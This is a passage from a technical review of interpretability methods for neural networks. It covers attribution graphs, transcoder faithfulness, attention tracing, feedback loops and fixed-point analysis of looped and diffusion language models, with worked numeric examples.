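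Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, discuss a similar test by Lindsey and colleagues. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Haiku answers "Austin", and the graph includes an intermediate feature for Texas. When the researchers replaced this feature with one for California, Haiku answered "Sacramento". Šekrst and Geld regard a graph as a hypothesis until someone tests it with such an intervention. They compare the replacement model to a model organism, an animal that biologists study in place of another, seldom testing how closely the two resemble each other. The comparison is fair, but they accept that intervening reduces the problem. The manipulated features belong to the transcoder, but the answer comes from the original model, so predictions from a badly wrong transcoder would tend to fail.

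However, Ameisen and colleagues ran coarse tests. They usually suppressed several features together and picked the range of layers that gave the largest effect. Setting features to zero often did not change the output, so they pushed them to negative values. They also froze the attention patterns, so the tests could not reveal errors caused by freezing attention. In the example with two positions, the output would have stayed at 1.8 in the test, as the graph predicts.

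Freezing attention also makes part of the agreement automatic. If feature A excites B and B excites C, suppressing A is almost certain to weaken B, because the test repeats the multiplication that produced the edge. Only the effects on C and anything after it test the graph.

### How prediction worsens with distance

In a more systematic test on 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues removed each feature in turn and compared the changes in later features with the influence that the graph implied. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean that the graph ranked all the effects correctly by size. The graphs are therefore a fairly good guide to which effects are large.

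Predicting the effects themselves is harder. Ameisen and colleagues disturbed the original model and its substitute in the same way and measured how closely the resulting changes agreed, which they call mechanistic faithfulness. One layer after the disturbance, the changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means exactly the same direction, and a normalized squared error of about 0.4.

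From layer to layer, the direction of the change became gradually less accurate, while its size could end up far off, especially with the larger transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the frozen divisors caused much of the error in size. They also froze attention in both models for this comparison, so agreement with the model as it normally runs is probably lower.

*DifFRACT* (2026) describes a related test on FLUX.1, an image-generation model. The researchers removed features in the original model and found that their graphs predicted the effects about as well as Ameisen and colleagues' graphs did. The 86 targets came from the researchers' own case studies, so they may not be typical.

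*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, recommends checking attributions against interventions and reporting two further measures. Necessity is the share of a behaviour that disappears when one removes a component, and sufficiency is the share that remains when one removes everything else. In the example with two positions, removing the feature with no edge lowers the output from 1.8 to 1.0, so its necessity is 44%. The survey also recommends testing whether people who have seen an explanation predict a model's behaviour better than people who have not. None of the experiments above did this. A similar test, of whether biologists can predict behaviour from pathway diagrams, is also missing.

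### Adding the causes of attention

In July 2025, Anthropic researchers published a way to fill the largest gap. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, use the fact that an attention head first calculates a score for each position and only then turns the scores into weights. The score depends on the residual stream at two places, the current position (the query) and the position that the head may take information from (the key). If one writes both as sums of features, each pair of features contributes

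(activation of the query feature) × (activation of the key feature) × (weight for the pair)

and the score is the sum of these terms, along with some for constant biases and reconstruction errors.

The head turns scores into weights using softmax, which raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total. In the example, if the other position has a score of 0, a weight of 0.9 needs a score of about 2.2. A query feature of 2, a key feature of 1.1 and a pair weight of 1 would multiply to give that score. Removing either feature removes the whole 2.2, and also removing the other changes nothing further. Separate edges for the two features could not show this, because the effects of edges are added together. Kamath and colleagues therefore list pairs of query and key features. They also calculate how much each head contributes to each edge of the graph.

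They used this method to revisit the Aunt Sally example. Features for "name of an aunt or uncle" on the word "Sally" partly explained why the relevant heads attended to it. When they suppressed these features in the keys of roughly 3 to 10% of the heads, Haiku stopped repeating "Sally" and gave generic names for aunts. They suspect that they had to alter so many heads because others compensate. When they froze the other heads' attention patterns, they needed to alter fewer than half as many. Freezing attention may therefore hide both causes and the model's ability to compensate for a lost part.

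In a multiple-choice question about World War II, researchers found "correct answer" features on the text of option B, and attention heads that attend to such features. When they weakened the features on B and added them to a wrong option, Haiku's choice could change. They could not fully work out how Haiku identifies 1945 as correct, because error terms hid some of the inputs.

A graph with frozen attention can also fail to show why a model gives different answers. Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. In both graphs, the features behind the answer received strong edges from features on the word "banana", and the differences between these edges did not explain the different answers. The edges ran through different attention heads, with one group attending to "banana" when the colour fitted and another when it did not. When Kamath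 and colleagues weakened a "yellow" feature and strengthened a "red" one in the queries of these heads, the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". The same heads seemed to help check whether 18 + 5 = 23.

Explaining the attention score at one position does not fully explain its weight, because the weight also depends on the scores at other positions. A score of 2.2 gives a weight of 0.9 if there is one other position with a score of 0, but only 0.5 if there are nine. Kamath and colleagues can inspect the scores at every position, but they have no automatic way to find which other positions matter.

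To separate the contributions of the heads, they replaced the transcoder with features of the residual stream at each layer. This makes the steps through the MLPs nonlinear, so the edges through them may apply even more narrowly to the one prompt.

### Slopes through a saturated softmax

A simpler method is to leave attention unfrozen and multiply each feature's activation by the slope of its effect. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) warn in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* that this tends to underestimate causal effects when the softmax is saturated, with nearly all the weight on one position. For a head with two positions, the slope of the weight w with respect to the score is w(1 − w). The table uses the same example, with values of 2 and 0 and one feature supplying the whole score.

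| Score from the feature | Attention weight | Output | Loss predicted from the slope | Actual loss if removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 1.46 | 0.39 | 0.46 |
| 2.2 | 0.90 | 1.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 1.99 | 0.07 | 0.99 |

The prediction gets worse as the feature gets stronger. The enzyme cycle described earlier behaves the same way. When nearly all the protein is active, a small change in the signal has little effect, but removing the signal switches the protein off.

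Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) deal with this by using the real softmax in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*. Their method, ACC++, starts with one head attending to one position. It splits what each earlier component wrote into separate signals that the head can read, and ranks these signals by their effect on the attention weight. The ranking uses integrated gradients, which average the slope from no signal to full strength. In the table, this would give the actual loss in every row. ACC++ then removes the highest-ranked signals one by one, recalculating the weight each time, until the weight falls below a threshold. It needs no replacement model and only one run of the original model.

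Franco and colleagues compared their graphs with those from an older version of the method, which used a linear stand-in for softmax. One task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the bottle to". In Gemma-2 2B, the average graph for this task shrank from 688 nodes and 7,086 edges to 87 nodes and 215 edges. In GPT-2 Small, it shrank from 205 nodes and 639 edges to 85 nodes and 154 edges. They conclude that many parts of the older graphs were spurious. But the new version also picks out signals more precisely, so these numbers don't show how much of the improvement comes from using the real softmax.

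The graphs also changed with the wording of the prompt. In GPT-2 Small, they fell into two clear groups according to the order of the names. One important head appeared in both groups but received very different signals in each. A graph for one sentence could therefore mislead someone about another sentence that poses the same problem.

ACC++ does not trace what made an MLP produce a signal. The original attribution graphs have nearly the opposite limitation, since they trace causes through the MLPs but treat attention as given.

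### From attribution to computation

Bushnaq and colleagues look for a model's mechanisms in its parameters, the numbers set by training. They split each table of parameters into a sum of simple pieces. Their training procedure aims for pieces of which only a few matter at any one token. The rest should be removable in any combination, including those a search has picked to do the most damage. The pieces and a small remainder add up to the original parameters, so the method doesn't replace the model with one that has a different structure. So far they have applied it to a small model with four layers and 67 million parameters.

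In one test, researchers rewrote a single piece of the model by hand to make it complete emoticons with the letter "o". This worked, but conventional fine-tuning on 947 examples achieved the same result with fewer side effects. The researchers say they deliberately chose an easy case.

Bushnaq and colleagues drew attribution graphs for their pieces too, but they say that such graphs leave the explanation incomplete. Calculating the model's output requires a computational graph, which adds the function that combines the inputs at each node.

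When x is 2 and y is 3, a node that calculates xy and one that calculates 3x + 2y have the same edges. Multiplying each input by its slope gives 6 and 6 for both nodes. But their outputs are 6 and 12, respectively, and doubling x changes them to 12 and 18. Similarly, the arrows in the bi-fan of four genes did not show whether a gene needed both activators or only one.

The graphs of Ameisen and colleagues do somewhat better because the edges into a feature add up to its input. Before pruning, such a graph reproduces the model's output on the prompt it was built for. A new prompt requires running the original model again to get new attention weights, divisors and error terms.

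Working out the missing functions could be very hard. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) notes that when components don't combine linearly, a complete causal account requires testing every combination of them, which takes 2ⁿ forward passes for n components. For 20 components, that is more than a million passes. If the components fell into four groups of five that did not affect one another, testing each group separately would take only 128.

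Bushnaq and colleagues have some early evidence that the parts of a model may form such groups. They measured how much each pair of pieces feeding an MLP's neurons acts on the same neurons at the same time, on a scale where a piece's overlap with itself is 1. In the first layer, most pairs scored far below 1. Many of the high-scoring pairs were related pieces or included one of a few pieces that overlapped with almost everything. They also argue that training should keep unrelated computations apart, because the model would make mistakes if, for example, looking up the Eiffel Tower's city interfered with arithmetic on the months of the year.

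This evidence is weak, as they stress. Two pieces can act on the same neurons without much effect on the output, and the second layer had many more strong overlaps, possibly because the method had split that layer badly. Another of their results suggests that interactions could still be a problem. They searched for combinations of supposedly unneeded pieces whose removal would change the output most. On a scale where 0 means no change, the change was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching and 40.2 after 320 steps.

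## Does a language model contain feedback, and would an attribution graph show it?

A single forward pass of a standard transformer, the design behind most language models, has none of the feedback loops that the switches and oscillators in the earlier sections depend on. Each layer runs once, using the results of earlier layers and adding its own. Ameisen and colleagues draw edges into a feature only from earlier layers, and only from the same or earlier positions in the text, so no path through an attribution graph can return to its start. The pass can't oscillate, and it can't settle at a steady level as a cell does, because it ends after a fixed number of layers. This lack of feedback is the strongest objection to comparing attribution graphs with pathway diagrams.

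The arithmetic of influence shows why loops matter so much. To find how strongly one node influences another, Ameisen and colleagues add up the paths of every length between them. If A is the table of direct influences, the total is

A + A² + A³ + …

where A² covers paths with two links, A³ covers paths with three, and so on. Without loops the series stops, because a path through n nodes has at most n − 1 links. A loop of strength r would contribute r on the first trip round, r² on the second and r³ on the third. These add up to r/(1 − r) if r is between 0 and 1, and grow without limit if r is 1 or more. A graph without loops has no such threshold.

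The objection is correct, but even without a loop, a network's arrows may not determine its behaviour, as the bi-fan of four genes showed. The objection also applies only to a single forward pass, and people rarely run a model just once. To write a paragraph, a language model runs once for each token, and each new token becomes part of the input to the next run. Image generators usually start from random noise and apply the same network several times to remove it. Even within one pass, successive layers may repeat much the same step on the same estimate.

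### Turning a loop into a chain

Any loop that runs in steps can be unrolled, or redrawn as a chain with a separate copy of each quantity for every step. If X and Y act on each other, the copy of X at step 1 acts on the copy of Y at step 2, which acts on the copy of X at step 3. The chain has no loops and is accurate for as many steps as it includes.

A system with a single number shows what the chain leaves out:

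x_(t+1) = tanh(w·x_t)

Here tanh is an S-shaped function that roughly equals its input near zero and levels off at −1 and 1. The parameter w is the strength of the feedback. The table shows two versions that both start at 0.1.

| Steps | x when w = 0.9 | x when w = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.090 | 0.110 |
| 5 | 0.059 | 0.156 |
| 10 | 0.034 | 0.235 |
| 20 | 0.012 | 0.408 |
| 50 | 0.0005 | 0.503 |

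After one step, the two versions are almost the same. Near zero, each step multiplies x by about w, so the first version decays to zero. The second grows but, because tanh flattens, settles near 0.50, where tanh(1.1x) equals x.

A fixed point of a system like this is stable if the slope of the update there is between −1 and 1. At zero the slope is w. When w rises past 1, zero becomes unstable and two stable fixed points appear, one positive and one negative. The system then acts as a switch, settling at the point with the same sign as its starting value. For example, a run with w = 1.1 that starts at −0.1 ends near −0.50.

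If w is −1.1, x ends up alternating between about 0.50 and −0.50 indefinitely. Updating in steps builds in a delay, which allows x to oscillate in a way that a single self-repressing molecule can't in an ordinary rate equation.

Now suppose someone draws the first three steps as an attribution graph. For both positive values of w, the graph is a chain of positive arrows, with edges of 0.090, 0.081 and 0.073 in one case and 0.110, 0.121 and 0.132 in the other. A careful reader would notice that the first run is shrinking and the second is growing, but the graph doesn't show where the growth will stop or that the threshold is at w = 1. The reader could work out both from the formula and the fact that every link uses the same w, but a graph of one run includes neither the formula nor that fact.

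### When layers repeat a step

Each layer of a transformer adds a change to the residual stream, much as each step of a simulation adds a small change to the amount of each molecule. The comparison is loose because every layer has its own weights, so the rule changes from one step to the next, and because there are few layers.

Ameisen and colleagues found repetition across layers when they traced an 18-layer model's response to the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" using transcoders that each cover a single layer. One seven-step path in the graph consisted entirely of Copenhagen features activating other Copenhagen features. Single-layer transcoders tend to learn the same feature again at every layer, as *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) explains. A cross-layer transcoder's features can write to all later layers, so in the cross-layer graph the whole chain shrank to features in layer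 1.

Merging makes the graphs easier to read. In one comparison, the average path from input to output had 2.3 links with cross-layer features and 3.7 without. Merging also reduces the risk that one missing feature will make the rest of the path untraceable.

However, the cross-layer graph no longer has the model's causal structure. In the single-layer version, some Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, which starts a chain in which Copenhagen and Denmark features strengthen each other. This looks like a positive loop unrolled across the layers. Ameisen and colleagues say that this chain is "invisible" in the cross-layer graph. If the original model also works this way, the cross-layer graph is wrong about the mechanism.

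Merging steps can also hide a nonlinear response. At w = 1.1, ten steps of the tanh system turn 0.1 into 0.235 but leave 0.5 almost unchanged. A single edge with a fixed weight could not replace those ten steps correctly for both starting values.

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* gives an example in which the true mechanism is known. The researchers built a two-layer network by hand to decide whether *a* differs from *b* and *c* differs from *d*. The first layer makes the two comparisons, and the second checks that both are true. They trained a cross-layer transcoder on all 16 possible inputs. It reproduced every output, but with enough pressure to use few features, it used none in the second layer. Instead, eight features in the first layer acted as a lookup table and wrote the final answer directly. The original network can't compute the answer without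 the one neuron in its second layer.

The training penalty encourages this shortcut. It depends on the combined length of everything a feature writes, and writing equally strongly to four layers only doubles that length compared with writing to one. Using four separate features would result in a larger penalty.

It is less clear how much this affects large models. In GPT-2 Small, the cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features in its first layer as in later ones, while single-layer transcoders did not have this imbalance. In Gemma 2 2B, nearly all the contributions to the output came from the first two layers of cross-layer features. Both results fit the researchers' explanation, but harmless merging of repeated features would also move activity to earlier layers. The researchers suggest checking whether the intermediate step points in a different direction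 from the final one, which would mean the model is calculating something new and not just amplifying.

### When output becomes input

Within a forward pass, information moves up through the layers and forward through the text. The token the model outputs then enters at the bottom layer of the next pass, closing a loop that can run for thousands of steps.

Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, studied models that write out long chains of reasoning and sometimes repeat the same text over and over. They counted a response as looping if it repeated the same long sequence at least 20 times. On competition mathematics problems, a small model looped in 30% of its responses when it always chose the most likely token, while the larger model it had learned to imitate looped in 4%. Looping became rarer as they raised the temperature, a setting that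 controls how random the choice of token is. Whether the same network loops can therefore depend on its temperature, which no graph of its features includes.

The models also became more confident with each repetition, which suggests positive feedback. However, Pipis and colleagues showed that loops can occur without it. They trained small models to find a path through a maze with five branches. In the training examples, the walker took the correct branch 70% of the time and went back to the start 30% of the time. A model that can't tell the branches apart gives each a 14% probability, so going back is the most likely single move. If the model always makes the most likely move, it goes back every time, even if its confidence doesn't grow.

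When one training example in 1,000 was an endless loop, the probability of going back rose towards 1 as the loop continued, but without those examples it stayed roughly constant. Repetition alone is therefore weak evidence of positive feedback. *Circular Reasoning* (2026) proposes a feedback mechanism in reasoning models in which repeated text fills the recent context, attention to it rises, and the model becomes more likely to repeat it. The usual attribution graph would not show this mechanism because it freezes attention.

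Feeding whole texts back to a model can also produce oscillation. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) asked older models such as GPT-4o to paraphrase a sentence, then paraphrase the result, for 15 rounds. The texts tended to alternate between two groups of similar wordings. The researchers measured this by comparing each version with the one two rounds earlier. On a scale where 1 means identical, GPT-4o scored 0.81 and Llama 3 70B 0.60.

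A text that had stopped changing would also score 1, so the score alone doesn't establish a cycle. The better evidence is that versions from even rounds resembled each other more than they resembled versions from odd rounds. This pattern continued when the researchers chose one of four prompts at random each round, and when four models took turns. The alternation resembles the tanh system at w = −1.1. A graph that explained every word of one paraphrase would still not show that the next one was likely to return to the earlier wording.

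### Graphs across generated text

*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) extends attribution graphs across the generated text. In its method, CAGE, the nodes are the tokens or sentences of the prompt and the answer, and the arrows run only from earlier text to later text. Because the graph is unrolled, it can include indirect influence without loops.

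Suppose a prompt has two sentences, P1 and P2, and the model writes two more, G1 and G2. G1 gets 0.8 of its influence from P1 and 0.2 from P2. G2 gets 0.1 from P1, 0.3 from P2 and 0.6 from G1. P2 has three times as much direct influence on G2 as P1 does. But both also influence G2 through G1, and when that is included, P1 has more total influence (0.1 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.58) than P2 (0.3 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.42).

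Walker and Ewetz tested this on mathematics problems with irrelevant sentences mixed in. They measured the share of relevant sentences that received roughly their fair share of the influence. CAGE did better than direct influence alone in 17 of 20 comparisons. For example, when they measured influence by blanking out sentences, CAGE raised the score for Llama 3 8B from 0.26 to 0.44, though more than half of the relevant sentences still did not receive roughly their fair share. In another test, they removed the highest-scoring sentences first and checked how quickly the original answer became unlikely. CAGE did better in all 80 of the comparisons they report in the main text.

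However, CAGE discards negative influences and scales the arrows into each node to add up to 1. Walker and Ewetz explain that negative values would otherwise produce "unstable magnitudes, oscillating signs" and cancellation, but these behaviors distinguish one feedback system from another. Each copy in the tanh chain has only one input, so CAGE would give every arrow a weight of 1 whether w was 0.9 or 1.1, and it would delete the arrows if w was −1.1. The two choices improved the scores, and Walker and Ewetz don't present the graph as a direct reading of the model's internal computation. CAGE is a reasonable tool for finding which parts of a prompt mattered, but it can't show whether influence grows, fades or changes sign.

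*Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) introduces AttriCoT, which avoids this problem because its scores can be negative and needn't add up to 1. AttriCoT removes one sentence at a time from the prompt or the reasoning, runs the model on what is left, and records how much more or less likely each later sentence becomes. A linear model turns these changes into scores for pairs of sentences. A text with 40 sentences needs about 40 forward passes.

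But AttriCoT keeps the later sentences fixed and measures how likely the model would be to write them again. To find out whether removing a sentence would stop a model from looping, a researcher would have to let it continue from that point, preferably many times. Wei and colleagues note that other researchers do resample reasoning this way, which takes much more computation. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) describes another method, FlashTrace, which also explains existing text, by following influence back through generated tokens for a limited number of steps.

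### A separate graph for each reasoning step

These graphs don't show the computation inside the model that leads from one sentence to the next. Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026) examined that computation in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, whose first version appeared in 2025. They built an attribution graph for each step of reasoning by Llama 3.1 8B, using a transcoder for each layer. They then trained a classifier to predict whether a step was wrong from statistics of its graph, such as the number of active features, the strength of their influence and how densely they were connected.

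They scored the method by the chance that it would rank a random wrong step as more suspicious than a random correct one, which is 50% for guessing. It scored 92% on made-up arithmetic problems, compared with 76% for the best method that did not use graphs. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems in ordinary language, the scores were 70% and 63%. Catching 95% of the wrong steps in GSM8K would have meant also flagging about 80% of the correct ones. The patterns that indicated an error also differed between kinds of task, and Zhao and colleagues say the method requires too much computation for routine use.

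This is good evidence that the shape of an attribution graph contains information about errors. Altering single features also corrected some faulty reasoning, so the patterns may be more than a correlation. But no edges join the graph of one step to the graph of the next. If a model makes an error in step 2 and then reasons correctly from the wrong number, the later graphs may look normal. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* also traces selected tokens to make a compact graph for each sentence.

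### A separate graph for each denoising step

Image generators are closer to the tanh system because they apply the same network at every step. *DifFRACT* traced FLUX.1[schnell], which turns noise into a picture in four steps. The researchers chose 20 image features and built a graph for each one at each step, 80 in all. At the first step, 89.9% of the influence in the graphs came from the text side of the network, which starts from the prompt. By the last step, this share fell to 5.4%, and the rest came from the image side.

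They tested this by suppressing the text features for "cat", which removed the cat from 72% of the pictures when done in the first two steps and from none when done in the last two. A second version of FLUX showed nearly the same shift. In Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the image side's share rose only to 64%, so how quickly the text loses its influence depends on the model.

The prompt had already shaped the unfinished picture by the last step, but the last graph treats that picture as an input without a history. A reader who saw only that graph might conclude that the prompt hardly mattered. Graphs from all four steps show the change, but they are four separate graphs of one feature each. The graphs also hold attention fixed. For image features, the features in the pruned graph account for only 46% of the target's input, and error nodes account for another 30%. Building one graph takes up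 to about 40 minutes on a high-end processor.

Some language models also work by denoising, starting with hidden tokens and revealing them over many steps. *Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models* (Aswal and Hudelot, 2026) measured how much each word of the prompt contributed at every layer and at a range of steps. The task was to judge whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences. The contributions were centred at almost the same depth for "Yes" and "No" answers, just above layer 7 of 24. But the model gave "Yes" a high probability from the first of 64 steps, while the probability of "No" stayed only just above 50%. This difference in timing came from the output probabilities, not the attributions.

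The method has a gap like the one in the image graphs. It measures the prompt's contribution at a given step by hiding the prompt but keeping the tokens that the model has already revealed, so it misses the prompt's earlier influence on those tokens.

The clearest evidence that feedback causes a behaviour in these models came from removing the feedback. Some diffusion language models use self-conditioning, which gives each step the previous step's estimate as an extra input. *A Dominant Self-Conditioning Direction Drives Repetition in Unconditional Continuous Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that a model trained without this input produced almost no repetition. In the model that had it, the feedback built up along essentially one direction as the text became repetitive, much as the single number x grows when w is above 1. The paper identifies that direction by comparing runs that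 became trapped in repetition with runs that did not. Subtracting it from the feedback at each step steered the model away from repeating itself.

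## What does dynamical analysis find in models that run in loops?

For the tanh system in the previous section, one slope showed whether a fixed point was stable. A neural network that updates thousands of numbers at once has a table of slopes, called the Jacobian, and the table's eigenvalues are used to test stability. In 2013 David Sussillo and Omri Barak described how to apply this test to recurrent networks, which feed their own state back into the same update at every step. They used a computer search to find states that the update leaves unchanged, or nearly so, then linearized the update at each state and examined the eigenvalues. One of their networks had learned to remember whether the last pulse on each of three inputs was up or down. It had eight stable fixed points, one for each combination.

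If d is a small disturbance from a fixed point and J is the Jacobian there, then

next d ≈ J × d

so each eigenvalue is the factor by which one pattern of disturbance grows or shrinks per step. The fixed point is stable if every eigenvalue has a size below 1. (For the gene circuits, which change continuously, the condition was a negative real part.) The size of the largest eigenvalue is the spectral radius.

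Take a network of two numbers:

x_(t+1) = tanh(a·x_t − b·y_t)

y_(t+1) = tanh(b·x_t + a·y_t)

When both units are at zero, the eigenvalues are a ± b·i, and their size is √(a² + b²). If a is 0.8 and b is 0.5, the size is 0.94 and small disturbances die away. If a rises to 0.9 and b stays the same, the size is 1.03. Small disturbances then spiral outwards, circling about once every 12 steps, until the flattening of tanh stops their growth.

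As with the single-number system, an attribution graph of the first step would not reveal the threshold. Starting from x = 0.1 and y = 0, its edges would change only from about 0.08 and 0.05 in the first case to about 0.09 and 0.05 in the second. The graph linearizes around one run to divide the output into contributions, while fixed-point analysis linearizes around states that the loop returns to, to test whether disturbances there grow. Fixed-point analysis can't replace the graph, since eigenvalues would not show that a model reached "Austin" by way of Texas.

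The method also needs the update to stay the same from step to step. In a standard transformer the update changes, because each layer has its own weights, but some newer language models repeat their layers.

### Which looped models settle?

A looped model usually processes the text with a few ordinary layers, applies a block of layers to the result several times, and then uses a few more layers to compute scores for the next token. Extra loops add computation without adding parameters.

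Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, ran four looped models for 128 loops on 256 problems from GSM8K. They measured how far each layer's output was from its value in the last loop. This distance is always zero at loop 128, so only an early fall suggests that the model has settled. The distance fell quickly in three models, but in the fourth, Ouro, the state kept drifting.

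| Model | Looped layers | Typical loops in training | Feeds the input back in? | Settles? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huginn | 4 | 32 | Yes | Yes |
| Retrofitted Llama | 6 | 32 | Yes | Yes |
| Parcae | 6 | 8 | Yes | Yes |
| Ouro | 24 | 4 | No | No |

After a model settles, its state still changes from layer to layer within each loop. If the full block turns a state X back into X, then the state just after the first layer also returns to itself after one full trip round the block. The same holds for every other layer, so each has its own fixed point and the model repeats the same closed path. Blayney and colleagues also proved that as the states stop changing from loop to loop, the attention patterns do too.

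In Huginn, about 0.02% of tokens oscillated or otherwise failed to settle, and a long system prompt raised this to 0.14%. Blayney and colleagues warn that the exact shares depend heavily on the thresholds they chose, but such behaviour was rare at every threshold they used.

The fourth column of the table matters because a loop that forgets its starting state can also forget the question. A one-number version of the loop is

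next x = ρx + e

where e is the input and ρ is the share of the state that carries over. If ρ is below 1, x settles at e/(1 − ρ), which still depends on the input. Without e, it would decay to zero whatever the text said. If ρ is 1 and e is 1, x grows by 1 in every loop and never settles.

Blayney and colleagues tested the effect of feeding the input back in untrained 12-layer networks, so that training could not explain the result. Every design was unstable when the input was not fed back. Feeding it back made most of them stable, but not the one with Ouro's arrangement of normalization steps. A less careful test would have classed one unstable design as stable, because the direction of its state seemed to settle. This happened only because the state kept growing, which made each loop's contribution relatively smaller.

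They also measured the counterpart of ρ in trained models, the spectral radius of the table that carries the state over. It was 0.24 in Huginn, 0.48 in the retrofitted Llama, and 0.45 and 0.52 in two other retrofitted models. All are below 1, but this is weak evidence of stability because the numbers leave out the rest of the block, which also depends on the state. For example, the update 0.5x + tanh(0.7x) has a carry-over of 0.5, but its slope at zero is 1.2, so zero is unstable. The calculation doesn't strictly apply to Huginn, which normalizes its state inside the loop. The direct measurements of settling are much better evidence.

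In a controlled test of the carry-over itself, Blayney and colleagues trained small, 140-million-parameter versions of Parcae with different values of ρ, using at most 16 loops. When ρ was 1, the state kept growing in later loops and the model's predictions got worse, but when ρ was 0.25, both stayed steady up to 128 loops. This fits earlier results on the larger models, in which extra loops harmed Ouro's performance but maintained or improved Huginn's.

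### Settling also depends on training

Two models with the same layers and the same number of loops can differ in whether they settle. In *Towards Looped Models Done Right*, Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained models that always ran for five loops. Running the trained models for 64 loops raised their perplexity, a measure of error in predicting text, by more than 25% when training had backpropagated through all five loops, but by at most 2% when it had backpropagated through only the last two.

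If a model has settled, the path it took matters less, so it may be able to store less of that path. To write the next token, a looped model normally stores what attention needs from earlier tokens separately for every loop. Huang and colleagues cite a test in which Huginn reused the last loop's version in every loop, and its GSM8K score barely changed. The same shortcut made Ouro's score collapse. Huang and colleagues' own 1.6-billion-parameter model was trained through all five loops, and the shortcut cut its score from 50.6% to 21.2%.

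Researchers still disagree about whether looped models should have fixed points. Ouro runs a small, fixed number of loops, so drift in the hundredth loop may not matter. Blayney and colleagues say it is unclear whether settling into a fixed point helps or restricts reasoning.

A settled answer doesn't show that the state has settled either. In *Prediction Dynamics in Depth-Recurrent Language Models*, Luo and Yu (2026) found that the top-scoring answer in Huginn and Ouro could already match the final one while the scores were still changing. For example, if three options score 3, 1 and 0, and the next loops add 2 to each, the first option still wins even though every score has changed.

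### One step or two with the same layers

In *Shared Weights, Selected Computations*, Wu, Hu and Zhang (2026) tested whether a model that repeats its layers also repeats one operation. In their task, every node in a graph points to exactly one other node, and the model has to follow the pointers for eight steps. They trained small models that looped two layers six or eight times, scoring only the final answer during training. They then read out the model's answer after each loop.

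In one model, the answer mostly moved one node per loop on some walks and two on others. Once it reached the target, it stayed there even if the model ran for more loops. The layers were the same throughout, so the difference must have come from something in the state.

To test whether the state was the cause, Wu and colleagues froze a six-loop model and trained two linear maps to adjust its state before one extra loop. One map was meant to make the loop advance by one node, and the other by two. Each map treats each token separately, so it can't look up the next node, and the frozen layers have to do that. The table shows the results on graphs that neither the model nor the maps had seen in training.

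| Map before the extra loop | Intended answer | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | One node further | 48.2% |
| One-node map | One node further | 99.6% |
| Two-node map | Two nodes further | 98.2% |

The control weakened as more loops were added. Applying the one-node map before each of two extra loops gave the right answer 93.6% of the time, but accuracy fell to 56.3% by the third loop. After eight extra loops with a mixture of maps, it was 10.1%, about the same as guessing among ten nodes. A map that works on the states the model normally produces may not work on the unusual states produced by earlier maps.

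Wu and colleagues then looked for the part of the layers that responds to the change. They ran the model once with each map and copied only the attention pattern from one run to the other, leaving the information at each position unchanged. Putting the two-node pattern into the one-node run raised the share of two-node answers from 0.1% to 65.9%. The reverse swap raised the share of one-node answers from 0.5% to 78.5%. They averaged these figures over three models they had picked because the models' answers advanced at both speeds, so the figures don't show how common such models are.

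Another test separated where the model attends from what it retrieves there. In one graph, C points to D. In a second graph, C points to E, and the model is about to move from A to B. Copying the attention pattern from the first run into the second should make the model attend to C but retrieve the second graph's entry, E. The model produced E in 77.8% of cases. When the attention head's output was copied instead, the model produced the first graph's answer, D, in 80.9% of cases.

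The effect also appeared in a version of Ouro with 2.6 billion parameters, after light extra training on a puzzle about who ends up holding a letter. Steering raised the number of eight-step puzzles the model solved from 0 to 251 out of 256. Using only the attention patterns from the steered run raised it to 248.

Freezing attention is a serious problem for an attribution graph of these models, because attention largely decides whether the loop takes one step or two, and the graph would treat it as given. A graph that included the pairs of query and key features that Kamath and colleagues trace could show more of the cause, but only for the state that entered that loop.

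Training determines which steps are available. Wu and colleagues trained five pairs of models, with both models in a pair starting from identical parameters. They corrected one model only at the end and the other after every loop, which was meant to encourage the second to move one node at a time. One-node maps then worked every time on the models corrected after each loop, but only 66.5% of the time on the others. Two-node maps worked 13.2% of the time on the models corrected after each loop and 50.5% of the time on the others. The maps seem to select among operations that the layers have already learned, and a diagram of the layers would be the same for both models in a pair.

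### Following the walk from loop to loop

Sesodia, Sock and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Loop*, studied a similar task, following a cycle of 16 nodes. They used linear probes, simple classifiers trained to read one piece of information from the model's state, to find when each node on the route appeared. On eight-step walks, models with 8 or 16 loops usually advanced about one node per loop, while models with four loops took several steps per loop. The models had not been given the intermediate nodes.

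An ordinary model with 32 separate layers worked differently, and it solved the task only when it learned more slowly. On four-step walks, probes found nothing beyond the starting node in the first 25 layers. The three intermediate nodes and the answer all appeared between layers 26 and 30.

Probes can pick up information that a model doesn't use, so Sesodia and colleagues also copied in the state from a walk that had started elsewhere on the same cycle. When they did this after the second loop or later, two of three models always finished the other walk and gave its answer, while the third did so only from the sixth loop. But the state is more than a record of the current node. When they copied it from a prompt with a different cycle, only one of five models gave the answer that such a record would imply.

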